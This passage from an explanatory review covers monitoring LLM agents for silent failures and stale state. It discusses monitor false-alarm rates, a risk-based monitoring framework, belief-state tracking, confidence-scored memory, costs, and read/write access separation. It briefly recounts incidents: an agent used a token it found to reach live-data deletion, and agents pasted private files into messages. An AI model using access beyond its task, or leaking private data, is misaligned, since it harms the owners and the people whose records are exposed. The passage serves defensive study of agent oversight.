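The monitor based on normal ranges caught most failures but also raised many false alarms. In the two arcade games and the simulated service, it raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked. In Craftax, it raised alarms on 68% of days when nothing had changed. Asking for broader checks led to more false alarms. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, the resulting monitors caught every failure but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged runs.

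### Matching monitoring to the possible damage

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that the need for monitoring depends on how much harm a failure could do, how easily someone could undo it, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Partnership on AI is a non-profit, and people from universities, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft helped write the report.

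Their framework treats payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. An agent that chooses its own tools or keeps memories between sessions needs closer monitoring than one that follows a fixed sequence, because its mistakes can spread in less obvious ways. Where the risk is high, they recommend several layers of checks, covering the time before an action, the action itself and longer runs of steps. The monitor would then stop the agent or hand the decision to a person.

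This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for archive-7, in which checking was worthwhile when the deletion was final and hardly mattered when a person could restore the volume in five minutes. However, it is easy to misjudge which case applies. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, so its assignment would have looked reversible, but the token it found could delete live data. Anyone using the framework therefore has to rate an agent by everything it can reach, including things its owner doesn't know about.

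Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm people with alarms or miss critical failures. The framework is an argument about priorities and sets no threshold for when to add a monitor.

### Keeping probabilities outside the model

A monitor can show that a reading is suspect, but the agent still has to decide what to believe. The *Belief-State Engine* makes that decision in ordinary code, using the belief update from Kaelbling and colleagues' model.

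The engine keeps a probability for every possible state and updates it after each action and observation. The language model receives these probabilities and a fixed description of the task, and picks the next action. It never sees the earlier actions and observations.

If the engine's model of the environment is correct, the language model needs nothing else from the history, but it may still choose badly.

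One test of the engine used GPT-4o on the two-door tiger problem. Each of the 40 games began with one reading of where the tiger was. One comparison agent saw only the latest reading, and another kept a written summary of what it believed. Both opened a door immediately in every game, and each avoided the tiger in 32 games (80%). The agent with the engine took an average of 1.45 more readings before opening a door, close to the best policy's 1.7 or so, and avoided the tiger in 38 games (95%). But in a separate set of 25 games it avoided the tiger only 84% of the time, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

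In the second test, the agent attacked a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, which gives 64 possible states. The agent with the engine scored −2.8 on average, compared with 7.9 for the agent with a written summary and −5.4 for the one that saw only the latest observation. The ranges of uncertainty overlapped so much that none of these differences is reliable.

Neither test included the usual agent design, in which the model sees a plain text history of its actions and observations. The paper's abstract lists such an agent among the comparisons, but the researchers did not run it because of the cost of calling the model. The tests don't cover stale state either, because the tiger moved only when the agent opened a door and the machines' condition never changed.

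To use the engine for archive-7, someone would have to specify the possible states and estimate how often volumes become attached and how often the listing is wrong. The engine flags any observation that has zero probability in every specified state, which can reveal that a state is missing. This check would not catch a frozen listing, because "not attached" is a possible observation.

Hiding the history can also remove information the agent needs. Suppose a command fails halfway through moving a volume's files. If the list of states has no entry for half-moved files, the model loses all trace of the error, although the files are still in two places. The error message is worth keeping until the damage is repaired.

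### Storing uncertain conclusions as uncertain

*Belief Memory* doesn't need a complete list of states. Its central example is an agent that calls a service several times and gets no reply. An ordinary memory system might store "the service has failed". The agent would then avoid the service and never discover that the service was only limiting how often the agent could call. Belief Memory would store both explanations, each with a score between 0 and 1.

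The language model extracts possible conclusions from each new observation and estimates how strongly the observation supports them. If a stored conclusion has score $p$ and the new support is $d$, its score becomes

$$p' = \min\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-d),\ 0.99\bigr).$$

A score of 0.7 with new support of 0.6 rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. If the observation supports a competing conclusion instead, the score drops to 0.25. When the agent later searches its memory, it gets the competing conclusions with their scores.

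The researchers tested Belief Memory on ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks. Agents using it succeeded in about 60% of tasks when they had half the available memories and 59% when they had all of them. The next-best memory system reached 54%. An agent without memory reached 22%, but it saw only the current observation, so this result does not compare Belief Memory with a plain text history.

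To isolate the effect of storing uncertainty, the researchers tested a version that kept only single, settled conclusions. It succeeded in 29% of tasks. The lack of scores may not fully explain this result, because other systems that store settled conclusions did much better. The altered version may have had other weaknesses. On questions about long conversations, the full version with GPT-4o-mini beat the best rival's published score by only 1.4 points out of 100.

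In another test, the researchers planted false conclusions in the memory and then supplied a mix of accurate and noisy observations. Belief Memory corrected nearly twice as many of the false conclusions as a system that stored conclusions as settled.

The scores are not reliable probabilities, and the researchers describe them as confidence scores. The formula treats every observation as independent evidence. If the listing of archive-7 is frozen and the agent reads "not attached" three times, with support of 0.7 each time, the score rises from 0.7 to 0.91 and then to 0.97, even though the second and third readings add no information.

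The rule for contradictions has the opposite weakness. A single conflicting observation lowers a score to 0.25, even if many earlier observations had raised it to 0.99. The new conclusion starts at 0.7 or higher, so one faulty reading can outrank a conclusion supported by many accurate ones.

Age affects only a conclusion's rank in the search results. A month-old note that archive-7 is unused will be harder to find, but if the agent finds it, the note will have the same score as on the day of the last reading. The design in *ERRAND* suits stale state better, because its stored probability that a fact no longer holds rises between checks.

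### What monitoring costs

In one comparison, the notes from Outcome Monitors added about 7% to the cost of the model calls and raised completion by 15 percentage points. A second model that reviewed each call before it ran added 498% to the cost and raised completion by only 3.75 points. SilentGuard makes no extra model calls, but it can send six extra searches to check one search with three conditions, which may be a problem if the service charges for searches or limits their number.

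False alarms can matter more than the resources a monitor uses. In one check, Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor caught 79.6% of silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of normal results. If one result in 1,000 is faulty, only about one alarm in 18 will be genuine, and a person who has to review every alarm may soon stop paying attention.

An agent can also react badly to a false alarm. On 114 attempts without faults, agents completed 74 tasks with Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor and 74 without it, but five tasks succeeded only with it and five only without it. The monitor could plausibly have lowered the average completion rate on such tasks by up to 5.3 percentage points. If the loss was that large, and the gain on faulty tasks was at the low end of its range, the monitor would do more harm than good unless at least 32% of tasks had a fault.

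However, Cao and colleagues found that a monitor that also reacts to harmless changes can still be worth using when failures last a long time and the agent can repair them. They replayed ten-day runs of the simulated service and deducted one day's output for each call to the agent. With the monitor based on normal ranges, the programs kept 81% of their full value, compared with 70% when they relied on their own checks. The monitor remained the better choice until the deduction reached 3.7 days of output per call. But each run allowed at most one repair session, after the first day with an alarm, so the calculation deducted nothing for later alarms. It also left out a human reviewer's time and patience.

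Monitors can also go out of date. If a shop introduces a new order status, a monitor that learned the old list will flag every order with that status until someone updates the rules. A monitor that reads from the same source as the agent will also share any errors that come from that source. If a status page is an hour old, the agent and its monitor can both read an outdated "not attached". The monitor tested against fabrication had a similar weakness, since it checked the agent's totals against the same shortened data the agent had used.

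### Read access and write access

Stored probabilities and monitors can't supply a fact that the agent has no way to read. The agent needs only read access to the inventory to learn about the tax records on archive-7, and to the other team's scheduler to learn about the midnight job.

A single password or token often lets an agent both read and change a system. DataTalks.Club's agent could check the actual contents of the AWS account with the command-line tool, but it could also delete them. Restoring the old Terraform state file improved the record but also increased what the "destroy" command could delete.

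A safer arrangement would give the agent a read-only login for the storage listing, the inventory and the scheduler. Its deletions would go through a separate tool that accepts only certain volumes and checks the necessary conditions as part of the deletion. The agent could then gather all the information it needed without being able to do more damage.

Monitors also need to separate calls that are harmless to repeat, such as searches, from calls that are not, such as payments. In the SilentGuard study, a simple method sent every call twice and repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run. SilentGuard did so 0.24 times per run, which is still too often for payments.

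Read access has its own risks. PocketOS's agent gained the ability to delete by reading a file that contained a token, so a read-only login is safe only if the readable files contain no credentials. Agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study pasted whole private files into messages when one fact would have been enough. An agent that can read the full inventory could do the same with customers' tax records. A tool that returned only whether a volume must be kept would give the agent the fact it needed without exposing those records.

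None of these trials varied read and write permissions separately, so the case for this arrangement rests on the accidents and on reasoning about them. The arrangement also can't make a necessary deletion safe by itself, because an agent whose job is to delete unused volumes has to be able to delete some and may still choose the wrong one.
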